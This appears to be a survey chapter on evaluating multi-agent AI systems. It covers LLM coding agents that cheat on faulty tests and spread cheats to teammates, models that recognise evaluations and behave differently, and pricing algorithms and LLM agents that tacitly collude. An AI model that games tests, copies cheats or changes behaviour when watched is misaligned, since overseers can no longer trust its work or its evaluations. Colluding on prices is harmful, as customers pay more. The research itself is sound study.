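Memory affected whether agents kept cheating. When agents received a new problem in the same conversation, those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated 70 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 percent. In the large networks, no agents cheated on the second problem. A simulation that resets its agents between tasks could therefore greatly understate cheating in a product that keeps long conversations, and could just as easily overstate it if the simulation keeps long conversations but the product doesn't.

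The choice of model mattered even more. One accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 percent for GPT-4.1 and from 17 to 58 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These results don't establish a lasting difference between the companies' models. Vaid notes that in a separate 2026 study by Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

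These experiments are strong evidence that cheating can spread among released models given ordinary instructions. They are weaker evidence of how often it spreads in real work, because Vaid usually planted the first cheat and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test.

### The objection to toy games

Cecilia Elena Tilli doubts that simulated dilemmas can show how advanced agents will behave. She gives four reasons in *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, an essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a nonprofit that studies cooperation between AI systems. The games are too simple to generalize from, and complex ones are hard to interpret. Framing heavily influences the agents' behavior, and the classic games are probably in their training data. Agents may seem cooperative because they are bad at strategy, which could give false reassurance. Finally, a model may recognize that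 it is being tested and behave differently.

Since she wrote, Ye and colleagues' results have strengthened the evidence on framing. The worry about training data also has some support. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) reports that showing a model solved examples reduced its success at finding equilibria in two-by-two games from 34 to 10 percent. Examples should have helped a model that was computing the answers, so this one may have been matching new games to familiar templates.

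Tilli's description of models as "not very strategic or goal-oriented" no longer fits the best ones, at least in games with clear rules. *GENSTRAT* (2026) had ten models play 27 games against an exact equilibrium strategy. The frontier models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, broke even, so nearly every move they made was a best response to it. But none of the ten models randomized the way the equilibrium does, so even the frontier models may be exploitable. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who always chooses rock breaks even against the equilibrium but loses every round to an opponent who notices the pattern.

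Coordination can be a separate difficulty. Tewolde and colleagues also tested models on the stag hunt and found that GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to play the better equilibrium. This need not be incompetence if the models doubted that their partners would cooperate.

Tilli's warning about false reassurance looks well founded given newer models' skill. GPT-4o sometimes worked out that one action was always better, then chose at random anyway to "stay unpredictable". Some of its cooperation was thus a mistake, and newer models that avoid it defect. A safety case that relied on GPT-4o's cooperation would have failed when its developer upgraded the model.

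Test recognition is harder to measure. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) counted how often models mentioned in their reasoning or explanations that a multi-agent task was a test or artificial scenario. GLM 5.3 did so in 19 percent of ordinary responses, Claude Fable 5.1 in 4 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 4 of 400. When told in the prompt that the task was an evaluation, GLM mentioned it only 46 percent of the time and Claude 29 percent. The rates for ordinary responses are therefore minimums, and GLM's may be higher partly because its full reasoning is visible.

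Suppose in the invented game both agents are Fast 20 percent of the time in real use but always Cautious when they recognize a test. If they recognize 40 percent of simulated runs, the simulated accident rate is 2.4 percent and the real one is 4 percent. Okamoto and colleagues sensibly tried to reduce the problem by placing their request in an ordinary workplace chat, but they didn't measure how often the models still recognized the test.

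### Studying properties instead of whole scenarios

Tilli proposes splitting the problem in two. Researchers would measure how strongly an agent has a certain property, such as willingness to keep commitments, skill at judging whom to trust, or a tendency to follow norms. They would separately study how that property affects groups. In symbols, if $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are the properties of the agents in a group, the aim is to learn a function $f$ such that

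$$H \approx f(x_1, \dots, x_n),$$

and then to measure each $x_i$ in many different tasks. In the invented game, the relevant property is the probability of playing Fast, and $f$ is $0.10\,(p+q)$. When a new model appears, a tester would only need to measure its $p$.

Small tasks have practical advantages over an artificial society. A tester can use many of them to check that a result doesn't depend on one framing, and they may be easier to disguise. A developer can also more easily act on a finding that agents copy accepted work than on a finding that a simulated company went wrong.

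Some properties depend on which other agents are present. GPT-5.6 Luna rarely cheated alone, so testing its honesty in isolation would not have shown what happened in teams. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a workshop version of the proposal, therefore adds interactive properties, which appear only in relation to other agents. For instance, a tester could measure how likely an agent is to cheat after seeing a cheat accepted, and use that number to predict how cheating would spread through a network.

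Tilli acknowledges that the approach may be sensitive to how researchers define the properties. If they overlook or misunderstand an important one, earlier analysis could become obsolete. This resembles the problem of missing strategies in an empirical game. She therefore still sees a use for full simulations, which can test whether agents with known properties produce the predicted outcome. Vaid's networks would be a good place to try this, because the experiments with small teams already provide many of the measurements.

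### When the simulated agents are the real ones

The argument for this method is strongest when the deployed agents will be language models. A company planning to use a team of coding agents can put the same model into the simulation, with the same instructions, tools and memory. It doesn't need to guess the agents' goals or assume that they pursue them well. The simulation also includes any quirks the model has, such as a strong response to the word "accepted", that nobody would have written into a payoff table.

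Anthropic found another such quirk in experiments with its own agents. Claude agents work together efficiently when one can treat another as a tool, with a defined request and result, but struggle as long-lived peers with separate goals and no clear hierarchy. An analyst who assumed competent, self-interested agents would have had no reason to look for this.

Cost is less of an obstacle than it seemed in early 2025, when Hammond and colleagues wrote that large populations of the most advanced agents were too expensive to simulate. Vaid ran hundreds of networked agents at a time on a commercial model, though on short tasks.

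The simulation has to reproduce the deployment as well as the model. Even a bullet list in the prompt can change how a model behaves, so a tester who uses the right model with a simplified prompt may be studying a different agent. The mix of models also matters, and a developer usually controls only its own model. The same caution applies to simulated markets, where language models may set prices in competition with rivals' programs.

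Even a simulation that uses exact copies of the deployed agents goes out of date when the developer, or another company whose agents share the same setting, releases a new version. But unlike a recording of human drivers, it is easy to update, because the modeler can rerun the same scenarios with the new model.

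## One risk under several assumptions: collusion between pricing algorithms

Sellers increasingly let software set their prices. Rival programs might keep prices high without being told to cooperate or exchanging messages, which economists call *tacit collusion*. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains that current legal theory focuses on explicit agreements, so tacit collusion is generally legal. Researchers have used several kinds of simulated agents to study whether pricing programs will collude this way, and their answers differ widely.

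### The repeated pricing game

Much of this research uses a game from Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*. Two firms set prices at the same time, see the results, and repeat this for many rounds. Their products are similar but not identical, so the cheaper firm attracts most of the customers but not all of them. With the usual parameters, firm 1's sales and profit are

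$$q_1 = \frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)} + e^{4(2-p_2)} + 1}, \qquad \text{profit}_1 = (p_1 - 1)\,q_1,$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the prices and each unit costs 1 to make. If the firms played only once, both would charge 1.47 in equilibrium and earn 0.22. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.93, and each would earn 0.34.

The *collusion index* places the firms' average profit $\bar r$ between the competitive profit $r^N$ and the monopoly profit $r^M$:

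$$\text{index} = \frac{\bar r - r^N}{r^M - r^N} \times 100\%.$$

The index is 0 percent at competitive profits and 100 percent at monopoly profits. Prices rise more slowly than the index at first. If both firms charge the same price, an index of 50 percent corresponds to a price of about 1.62, which is 10 percent above the competitive price. An index of 85 percent corresponds to a price 20 percent above it.

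High prices are tempting to undercut. If one firm charges 1.93 and the other cuts its price to 1.66, the cheaper firm earns 0.41 in that round and its rival earns 0.20. Suppose the rival responds by charging the competitive price forever. The firm that cut its price gains about 0.076 once and loses about 0.116 in every later round. If it values profit one round later at a fraction $\delta$ of profit now, the cut doesn't pay when

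$$0.076 \;\le\; 0.116\,\frac{\delta}{1-\delta}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \delta \ge 0.40.$$

For patient firms, both high and low prices can therefore be equilibria, as in the game with Cautious and Fast agents.

### Identical agents that learn together

Calvano and colleagues used *Q-learning*, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. The algorithm keeps a table with an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the long-run profit from charging price $a$ when $s$ was the last pair of prices. After each round, it updates one entry:

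$$Q(s,a) \;\leftarrow\; Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\big[\,r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big].$$

Here $r$ is the profit the algorithm just earned, $s'$ is the new pair of prices, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how much the estimate changes. The algorithm first chooses prices at random, then relies more and more on the table.

Calvano and colleagues tested pairs of identical algorithms under many different settings, running 1,000 sessions for each. The average index after training was between 70 and 90 percent. Nobody had instructed the algorithms to collude, and they could communicate only through prices.

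High prices could also mean that the algorithms had failed to learn which prices were most profitable. To check, the researchers forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single round. The other algorithm cut its price too, and both then gradually returned to their earlier prices, usually within five to seven rounds. The first cut was unprofitable in more than 95 percent of cases. When the researchers trained algorithms that gave much less weight to future profits, with $\delta = 0.35$, the index fell to 16 percent. Both results suggest that the threat of retaliation kept prices high.

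Collusion also persisted with more firms and with unequal costs. The index was 64 percent with three firms and 56 percent with four. It was 75.9 percent with two firms when one had half the other's costs.

The main objection is that the algorithms took so long to learn. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, put the learning time at around 1.5 million rounds, or more than 40 years if the firms changed prices every 15 minutes. More advanced algorithms may weaken this objection, since *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that they reached collusion much faster in some runs.

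A firm could also train its algorithm in a simulation before using it, but the algorithm would face a rival it had never trained with. When Calvano and colleagues paired algorithms from different sessions, the index dropped from 85 to about 20 percent, because much of what the algorithms had learned was how to cooperate with one partner. With further training, the index recovered to somewhat below its original level in less than a tenth of the original training time.

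### Designers who choose the learning settings

Calvano and colleagues gave both algorithms the same settings, but real competitors would each choose their own. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues, 2025) treats that choice as a game between two designers. Each designer chooses a learning rate, a value of $\delta$, and the share of rounds in which the algorithm picks a random price. With ten options for each setting, a designer has 1,000 possible algorithms. The researchers simulated all one million pairs 40 times each.

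The algorithms started untrained and played for 40,000 rounds. A designer's payoff was the average profit over all rounds, so mistakes made while learning reduced it. The pricing game was also harsher than Calvano and colleagues' version, because the firm with the lower price got every customer.

This game between designers had a single equilibrium, in which both chose a learning rate of 0.12, a $\delta$ of 0.22, and random prices 28 percent of the time. Prices fluctuated a lot, and average profits were only slightly above the competitive level. With $\delta = 0.22$, profit two rounds away counts for only 5 percent of its value, so later retaliation is a weak deterrent.

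The equilibrium depended on counting profits during learning. When Carissimo and colleagues judged the algorithms only by their final behavior, designers had no reason to avoid expensive experiments, and the equilibrium moved to a $\delta$ of 0.99 and random prices 44 percent of the time.

Carissimo and colleagues conclude that highly collusive prices require designers to coordinate their settings. They call this coordination *algorithm orchestration* and consider it a form of explicit collusion. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this conclusion. Each algorithm on the designers' menu experimented at a constant rate, while Calvano and colleagues' algorithms experimented less over time. The menu also had no previously trained algorithms, although a firm can train an algorithm against a copy of itself without contacting a competitor.

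### Firms that choose among trained policies

Luo and colleagues studied firms that do have trained algorithms. They ran 500 training games between pairs of Q-learning algorithms, which produced 1,000 policies, and measured two properties of each policy. *Cooperativeness* is how much the policy earns with its training partner. *Robustness* is how much it earns against an opponent that plays the best response to it. Both are averages of the policy's long-run profit over all possible starting prices. They then selected three groups.

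| Group | Profit with training partner | Profit against a best response |
|---|---|---|
| Less colluding | Bottom third | Middle third |
| Colluding | Top third | Bottom third |
| Robustly colluding | Top third | Top third |

A trained policy can keep learning after deployment, so each firm also chose how quickly its policy would adapt. Luo and colleagues combined each group with learning rates of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.005, and added an untrained policy with a rate of 0.5, which gave ten strategies for an empirical game. They drew policies at random from each group and never matched a policy against itself or its training partner. Each match lasted 10,000 rounds, or about three months with a price change every 15 minutes.

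When both firms had costs of 1, collusion was an equilibrium. In the pure equilibrium, both firms chose a colluding policy that adapts quickly, and the index reached about 70 percent. In the mixed equilibrium, which the researchers selected by maximum entropy, firms chose that policy about half the time and a robustly colluding policy otherwise, and the index was around 50 percent. Pairs that had trained together exceeded 80 percent with little or no further learning.

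The 70 and 50 percent figures are running averages over 100 rounds. Profits over the whole three months were lower because the policies needed time to adjust to each other. The next table gives indices for the whole period, calculated from the paper's average payoffs. Those payoffs have only two decimal places, so each index could be off by several points.

| Costs and length of play | What firms choose in equilibrium | Index over all rounds |
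|---|---|---|
| Both 1, 10,000 rounds, pure equilibrium | Colluding, fast adaptation | 50% |
| Both 1, 10,000 rounds, mixed equilibrium | Half colluding, half robustly colluding | 35% |
| Both 1, 3,000 rounds | Mostly robustly colluding, slow adaptation | 20% |
| Both 0.8, 10,000 rounds, mixed equilibrium | Mostly robustly colluding or less colluding | 20% |
| 1 and 0.8, 10,000 rounds | High-cost firm mostly robustly colluding, low-cost firm less colluding | 30% |

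With only 3,000 rounds, firms have less time to recover from being exploited, so they prefer policies that are robust from the start. The index also fell when both firms had lower costs. Lower costs leave more profit to share, which could favor collusion, but they also make undercutting more profitable.

The outcome also depends on what a policy initially expects of its rival. Luo and colleagues could set a policy's initial estimates to reflect an expectation that its rival would collude or that it would compete. When firms could choose either kind, the equilibrium contained only robustly colluding policies that initially expected competition, and the payoffs imply an index of about 25 percent.

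Luo and colleagues conclude that collusion no longer persists when the firms' costs are 1 and 0.8. The low-cost firm can gain more by undercutting, so it chooses a competitive policy that barely adapts. By contrast, Calvano and colleagues found 75.9 percent with a larger difference in costs, but their algorithms were identical and had trained together. Even so, both firms' payoffs in Luo and colleagues' experiment remain above the competitive level. Some of that profit may come from early rounds, before the policies settle, but the data support weaker collusion better than no collusion.

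### Why the two strategic analyses disagree

Both teams let self-interested firms choose their algorithms, but only Luo and colleagues found an equilibrium with clearly collusive prices. The length of play alone can't explain the difference, since Carissimo and colleagues' algorithms played four times as many rounds. But those algorithms started with no experience, and Calvano and colleagues' results suggest that 40,000 rounds is far too few to learn collusion from scratch. Luo and colleagues' policies had already learned to collude, at no cost to the firms, and only needed to adapt to a new partner.

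The strategies available to the firms also differed. All of Luo and colleagues' Q-learning policies used $\delta = 0.95$, so no firm could choose the impatient algorithm that both designers chose in Carissimo and colleagues' equilibrium. Carissimo and colleagues' designers couldn't choose a trained policy. Neither equilibrium has therefore been tested against the kind of strategy that succeeded in the other study. A useful next experiment would offer firms both kinds and charge them a realistic price for training.

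The difference between the pricing games may also matter. When the cheaper firm gets every customer, a firm that charges slightly more can lose all its sales, while in Luo and colleagues' market it would lose only some of them.

### Other learning algorithms

Luo and colleagues repeated their analysis with *upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithms, which favor prices that have earned high profits but add a bonus for prices they have rarely tried. Collusion was stronger than with Q-learning. Payoffs in the equilibria among UCB strategies correspond to an index of nearly 70 percent over all 10,000 rounds.

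However, many UCB policies were easy to exploit. When the researchers added an untrained Q-learning algorithm to the menu, it was a best response to most of the UCB strategies and made up 48 percent of the new mixed equilibrium. The same algorithm had done poorly against trained Q-learning policies.

Many other learning algorithms don't collude. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) tested seven algorithms in a market where the cheaper firm gets every customer. After 10 million rounds, 20 of the 21 pairings without UCB had competitive prices, but two UCB algorithms paired with each other kept prices 93 percent of the way from cost to the highest price allowed.

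### Language models that set prices

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents to maximize long-run profit in the same two-firm market. The agents reached high prices quickly, without needing hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn, and their written plans expressed concern about price wars.

Luo and colleagues couldn't replicate this result because the original models were no longer available. They used GPT-5 mini instead, in 50-round games with four possible prices. With no record of earlier play and no strategic advice, it charged the competitive price unless the game happened to start at high prices. Its behavior changed when the researchers put such a record in the prompt.

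Two of the six strategies compared formed collusive equilibria. One had a record of games against a program that copies its rival, along with advice to predict the other player's strategy and respond to it. The other had a record of games against a robustly colluding Q-learning policy, but no advice. When these strategies played themselves or each other, their payoffs imply an index of about 60 to 75 percent. A firm might create such a record without intending to collude, by testing its agent in a simulation before using it.

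Lee studied markets with four firms and models from four companies. When all the firms used the same model, the index was 79 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 72 percent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24 percent for a DeepSeek model. GPT-5 nano earned no collusive profit because its prices drifted above the monopoly price and drove customers away.

Luo and colleagues had also tried GPT-5 nano, and found that it usually went straight to the competitive price. They told the model the demand formula and offered no price above the monopoly level, whereas Lee withheld the formula and allowed any price from 0 to 5.

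Even the form of the agent's answer can matter. Bichler and colleagues found that language-model agents could keep prices high when they saw every recent price and chose a new price each round. But agents playing each other moved toward competitive prices when they saw only a summary and chose probabilities for a range of prices every 25 or 50 rounds.

Variety in pricing agents' goals, information or learning methods may protect customers from collusion better than variety in who made the agents. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026), two patient language-model agents charged 22 percent more than the competitive price. The markup was 10 percent when one agent cared only about short-term profit, 7 percent when one had less market data, and 2 to 8 percent when one was a Q-learning algorithm. Pairing a larger model with a smaller one made almost no difference,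 and Lee found that markets with a mix of companies' models were not significantly less collusive overall.

### What a regulator could conclude

The experiments by Calvano, Carissimo, Luo and their colleagues together justify concern about pricing algorithms, because they show that algorithms can keep prices high without being told to and that firms can have a selfish reason to keep using such algorithms. A regulator therefore shouldn't treat a lack of messages between firms as evidence that prices are competitive. Lee also cites some evidence from real markets, a study of German gas stations by Assad and colleagues. It found that profit margins rose when both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

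The experiments don't show how common algorithmic collusion is, and none of the index values is a forecast for a real industry. Carissimo and colleagues acknowledge that their greatest limitation is not knowing which algorithms companies use. A regulator also can't infer from their equilibrium that independent firms will compete, or that firms with high prices must have coordinated their algorithms. The firms in Luo and colleagues' study chose their strategies separately and still reached collusive prices when their costs were equal.

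This matters for a test that Carissimo and colleagues propose, which compares two firms' prices with those that Q-learning algorithms set at the designers' equilibrium. The algorithms' prices are low on average, similar for both firms, and noisy, and prices that don't fit this pattern fail the test. A steady competitive price would also fail, because it isn't noisy, so a failure would be poor evidence of wrongdoing. The test could still help an investigator decide which markets to examine.

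Luo and colleagues suggest looking at how algorithms adapt. If two algorithms reach very high profits with almost no adjustment, they may have trained together. This could be a useful clue, but untrained algorithms with identical starting estimates also exceeded 80 percent, so two firms that had separately bought the same software might appear to have colluded.

Calvano and colleagues propose that authorities obtain the firms' algorithms and test them in a close replica of the market. This would remove much of the guesswork about how the agents behave. For a language-model agent, the authorities would also need its record of past prices, the format in which it receives new prices, and the rules for when it can change its own price.

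## Testing whether a conclusion survives a change of agents

The studies of pricing algorithms reached different conclusions partly because they assumed different agents. A modeler who doesn't know which assumption is right can repeat a simulation with several agent specifications and see which conclusions stay the same. Philosophers of science call this *robustness analysis*, and they disagree about how much it proves.

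### Agreement between imperfect models

The best-known statement of this method comes from biology. Levins (1966) argued in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that natural populations are too complicated for exact equations, so every usable model contains false simplifications. Levins proposed studying a problem with several models that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways. If the models all give a similar result, that result probably doesn't depend on any one simplification.

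Weisberg (2005), in *Robustness Analysis*, illustrates this with a model of $V$ prey and $P$ predators:

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = rV - aVP, \qquad \frac{dP}{dt} = abVP - mP.$$

The prey multiply at rate $r$, and the predators die at rate $m$. The parameter $a$ determines how many prey the predators catch, and $b$ determines how many young they raise from that catch. Both populations rise and fall forever around averages of $m/(ab)$ prey and $r/a$ predators, so the ratio of average predators to average prey is $rb/m$. A pesticide that kills both species lowers this ratio because it lowers $r$ and raises $m$.

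If the prey also have only enough food to support $K$ of them, the ratio becomes $rb/m - r/(aK)$. The endless cycles disappear, but the pesticide still favors the prey. The pesticide also favors the prey in a model where each predator can eat only a limited amount, so its effect is robust, unlike the cycles. Chen's elimination games showed a similar pattern. The percentage of agents lost varied greatly between language models, but removing the poorest agent was never clearly the safest rule.

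Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober objected in 1993 that agreement between models is not evidence about the world. As Weisberg summarizes their argument, a result that follows from every model must be true if at least one of the models is true. But if all the models are false, or nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement proves nothing, and modelers use robustness analysis precisely because their models are false. The models may agree only because they share an error. For example, the same trap worked against Go programs with two different network designs, both trained by self-play.

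In *A Response to Orzack and Sober* (Levins, 1993), Levins replied that a model can be partly true. Let $C$ be the core that all the models share, $V_1, V_2, \dots$ the parts that differ, and $R$ the result. If $C$ implies $R$ in combination with each of the variable parts, then

$$C \text{ and } (V_1 \text{ or } V_2 \text{ or } \dots) \;\Rightarrow\; R.$$

If the variable parts cover every possibility, $C$ alone implies $R$. Levins relies on observation to determine separately whether $C$ is true.

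This reply answers the objection that robustness analysis replaces evidence, but it also limits what the method can do. In a multi-agent simulation, the core is the environment, the payoffs and the harm measure, and the variable parts are the agent specifications. Changing the agents can't reveal an error in the core. Wellman and colleagues note that a simulator may only approximate the real situation, and that error will affect every agent placed in it. The agent specifications tested also rarely cover every possibility, because nobody can list all the strategies.

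Harris (2025) adds in *Robustness Reexamined* that agreement between models can be explained by a fact about the world only if the models can detect that fact. Harris compares this to a bathroom scale, whose reading reflects a person's weight only if the scale works. Three simulations without accidents are therefore evidence of safety only if they would have shown accidents in an unsafe system. A modeler can partly check this by adding a known danger and seeing whether the simulations reveal it.

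Disagreement can be more useful than agreement. *Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen, 2023) describes a team that failed to reproduce earlier findings about how scientists share information, then identified the assumptions responsible, which showed where the earlier findings apply. The conflicting planner rankings in traffic simulations are similarly useful because they point to replayed cars as a likely cause.

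### Six predictions for one game

The next table lists six predictions for the invented game. In the first four, the agents can choose only Cautious or Fast, and in the last two they can also choose Exploit. The final column gives the most that either agent could gain by switching to any of the three strategies.

| Agent specification | Predicted behavior | Accident rate | Largest gain from switching |
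|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written caution | Both Cautious | 0% | 1 |
| Payoff-dominant equilibrium | Both Cautious | 0% | 1 |
| Mixed equilibrium | Each Fast one time in three | 6.7% | 1 |
| Risk-dominant equilibrium | Both Fast | 20% | 0 |
| Best response to caution | One Cautious, one Exploit | 30% | 2 |
| Repeated best responses | Both Fast | 20% | 0 |

A modeler needs only one row to show that accidents are possible. The best response to caution is enough, because it shows that a self-interested partner can cause accidents with a Cautious system. The two rows with no accidents don't weaken this conclusion, but the modeler should check whether a real agent could play Exploit.

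For a claim about frequency, the table gives a range from 0 to 30 percent. The average of the six rates is about 13 percent, but it isn't a meaningful estimate because it depends on how many methods the modeler happened to try. The two zeros aren't independent evidence, since both specifications predict the same behavior and must therefore give the same accident rate. The two predictions of 20 percent also describe the same behavior, but their agreement is more informative because one method included Exploit and the other didn't. Both methods still assume that agents know their payoffs and pursue them.

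Other knowledge can narrow the range. If agents can discover Exploit and their owners keep switching to more profitable strategies, only the two Fast agents are stable, so 20 percent is the best long-run forecast. If the developer knows its own system will stay Cautious and is unsure only about the partner's behavior, the six rates become 0, 0, 3.3, 10, 30 and 10 percent.

A claim about the worst case fails if any row exceeds the tolerable level. With a limit of 25 percent, the first four specifications would all pass, and only the best response to caution would exceed it. But two Exploit agents have an accident rate of 50 percent, which is higher than any rate in the table. The table omits that pair because none of the six methods predicts it as its final answer.

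### A procedure for testing a conclusion

The regulator's fine from the section on equilibrium selection is a good test case. A fine of 2.1 for playing Fast makes Cautious the better of the two original strategies whatever the other agent does, so the predicted accident rate is zero.

The modeler should first write down the exact claim, the agents and period it covers, and what result would refute it. "The fine reduces accidents" is easier to establish than "the fine eliminates accidents." Levins similarly favored flexible models that predict which of two quantities is larger rather than their exact values.

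The next step is to vary the agents. Houkes and colleagues distinguish changes to a model's parameters, to its structure, and to the framework that represents the problem. To test the fine, the modeler could change how often agents make mistakes (parameters), add new strategies (structure), or replace the payoff table with language models that read about the situation (framework). In a quantal response equilibrium with $\kappa = 1$, the fine lowers the accident rate from 16 percent to about 1 percent. The conclusion that the fine reduces accidents therefore holds for these imperfect agents, but the conclusion that it eliminates them does not.

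The agent specifications should have different weaknesses. Hand-written agents don't invent strategies, imitation agents may not adapt to a new rule, and equilibrium agents don't make careless mistakes. Ten versions of one hand-written rule are therefore a weaker test than one such rule and one trained opponent. Houkes and colleagues argue more generally that using many models is no protection if they all share a false assumption.

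The modeler should also search directly for behavior that would reverse the result. In this example, Exploit reverses it if the fine applies only to Fast. Exploit then earns more than either alternative whatever the other agent does, so both agents choose it. The accident rate rises to 50 percent, compared with 20 percent for two Fast agents without the fine. Fast had been the best response to Exploit, but the fine makes Fast earn less than Exploit.

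The payoffs show what to look for even before anyone has found Exploit. Two Cautious agents earn 4 each, so any strategy that escapes the fine and earns more than 4 against a Cautious partner will undermine the result. The regulator could ask engineers whether there is a profitable way to cut corners that the legal definition of Fast doesn't cover.

If the regulator extends the fine to Exploit, Cautious is again the best choice whatever the other agent does, and the predicted accident rate returns to zero. But Exploit no longer tests the rule fairly, because the regulator wrote it with Exploit in mind. A separate team should therefore hold back some agents until the design is final, as Melting Pot does for trained agents. If the design fails against them and the regulator revises it, the next test needs new held-out agents.

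The modeler should report the full range of results, including those from specifications where the claim fails. For each search, the report should give the method, the number of attempts, the computing power, and what the attacker could observe. It should also state whether the search could find a weakness the modeler already knew about. Readers need these details because a failed search gives only a lower bound on the possible harm.

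### Security games with human attackers

Research on *security games* shows what can happen when modelers test their assumptions on people. In these games, a defender has too few guards to protect every target and assigns them at random. The attacker knows the probability that each target has a guard and chooses one target. If target $t$ has a guard with probability $x_t$, and the attacker receives a reward $R_t$ for success and a negative payoff $P_t$ for failure, the attacker's expected payoff is

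$$U_t = x_t P_t + (1 - x_t) R_t.$$

A traditional defense assumes a perfectly rational attacker, who always chooses the target with the highest $U_t$. In 2011, Rong Yang and colleagues introduced BRQR, a defense against an attacker who follows the quantal response model, and so is more likely to choose better targets but doesn't always choose the best one. *Analyzing the Effectiveness of Adversary Modeling in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yang and colleagues, 2013) reports that BRQR did significantly better than the previous leading defenses.

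In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues, in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*, proposed a defense called MATCH, which doesn't try to predict the attacker's mistakes. It limits their cost to the defender:

$$\text{defender's loss} \;\le\; \beta \times \text{attacker's loss}.$$

Both losses are relative to the outcome when the attacker chooses its best target. With $\beta = 1$, an attacker who loses half a point by choosing a different target can reduce the defender's payoff by at most half a point. Setting $\beta$ to zero gives the same guarantee as a defense designed for the worst case, and a very large $\beta$ gives the defense against a perfectly rational attacker.

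Pita and colleagues compared MATCH with BRQR in an online game with eight gates and three guards. The 363 participants, whose pay depended partly on their scores, played 8,823 games. In the four payoff settings recommended by earlier research, the two defenses placed their guards almost identically. Settings where two assumptions lead to the same design can't show which assumption is better, so the researchers added 100 more, with defenses that ranged from very similar to very different. MATCH did at least as well as BRQR in more than 90 percent of the 104 settings.

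Nguyen and colleagues suspected that BRQR had lost because it used the wrong model of people. They kept the random element of quantal response but replaced the expected payoff with a simple weighted sum:

$$\hat U_t = -9.85\,x_t + 0.37\,R_t + 0.15\,P_t.$$

They estimated the weights from the choices of 33 people in 10 games. The two formulas can give very different predictions. Suppose gate A has a guard half the time, a reward of 8 and a penalty of −2, while gate B has a guard 10 percent of the time, a reward of 3 and a penalty of −8. The expected payoff is 3 at gate A and 1.9 at gate B, so a perfectly rational attacker always chooses A. The original quantal response model, with the rationality parameter Yang's team had estimated, gives A a 70 percent chance of being chosen. The new model gives A only a 23 percent chance, because it puts much more weight on avoiding guards.

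The new model predicted a distribution of choices statistically consistent with people's actual choices in 51 of 100 other payoff settings, compared with 8 for the original. Although it was wrong in the rest, it was accurate enough to improve the defense.

Nguyen and colleagues tested the resulting defense, SU-BRQR, in experiments with 547 people and 11,102 games. Participants in the eight-gate game received \$1 plus a performance bonus. The table shows which defense earned a significantly higher average payoff in 22 payoff settings.

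| SU-BRQR compared with | SU-BRQR better | Other defense better | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATCH | 13 | 1 | 8 |
| MATCH with the new attacker model | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| MATCH with a tuned $\beta$ | 8 | 2 | 12 |
| MATCH with both changes | 5 | 3 | 14 |

The 2012 result suggested that defenders should avoid modeling attackers, but the later experiments showed that the problem was one particular model. Those experiments don't show that modeling always beats robustness, since MATCH improved when it used the new attacker model and came close to SU-BRQR with both changes. Similarly, a modeler shouldn't reject all imitation or all equilibrium analysis just because one version performed badly.

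Nguyen and colleagues also tested security intelligence experts, who were current or former members of an Israeli intelligence unit. The experts behaved more rationally than the online workers, but SU-BRQR still did better than a defense that assumed perfect rationality. Its advantage over MATCH was more limited.

These experiments measure the defender's average payoff against particular groups of people, so they are better evidence about typical attacks than about the worst case. Both teams excluded participants who failed to choose an obviously best target, although some real attackers may be just as careless. The participants also risked only a small bonus. Using the human weights for AI attackers would be a guess, but a developer could run the same experiment with language models or trained agents choosing the gates.

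### Safety factors

Even a well-tested simulation may underestimate real failures. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, advise organizations that control all the agents in their own systems. They suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate $p$ by a *safety factor* $n$:

$$\text{estimated real failure rate} = p \times n.$$

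The factor should be small for a well-validated simulation of a limited environment and larger for a complex one. With a factor of 5, for example, a simulated failure rate of 2 percent becomes an estimate of 10 percent. This is more cautious than using the simulated rate directly, but the estimate is no more reliable than the evidence for the factor.

A single factor may not convert programmed agents' losses into language models' losses even within one set of experiments. In Chen's elimination games, the language models' losses were up to about 18 times the programmed agents' losses under the rule that removes the poorest agent, but about half of them or less under the rule that removes an agent at random.

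Multiplying the rates for two designs by the same factor, such as 18, also never changes which design looks safer, so it can't correct a ranking that is wrong because the simulation's agents are unrealistic.

A developer could estimate a factor by comparing simulated and real failure rates for earlier systems. Reid and colleagues recommend testing in stages, from simple simulations to realistic tests in isolation, limited pilots, and full deployment with monitoring. Each stage can show how far off the previous one was. But they warn that closer human supervision during a pilot can hide coordination problems. A factor estimated from past systems may also be wrong for a new one, particularly if other agents change their behavior in response to it.

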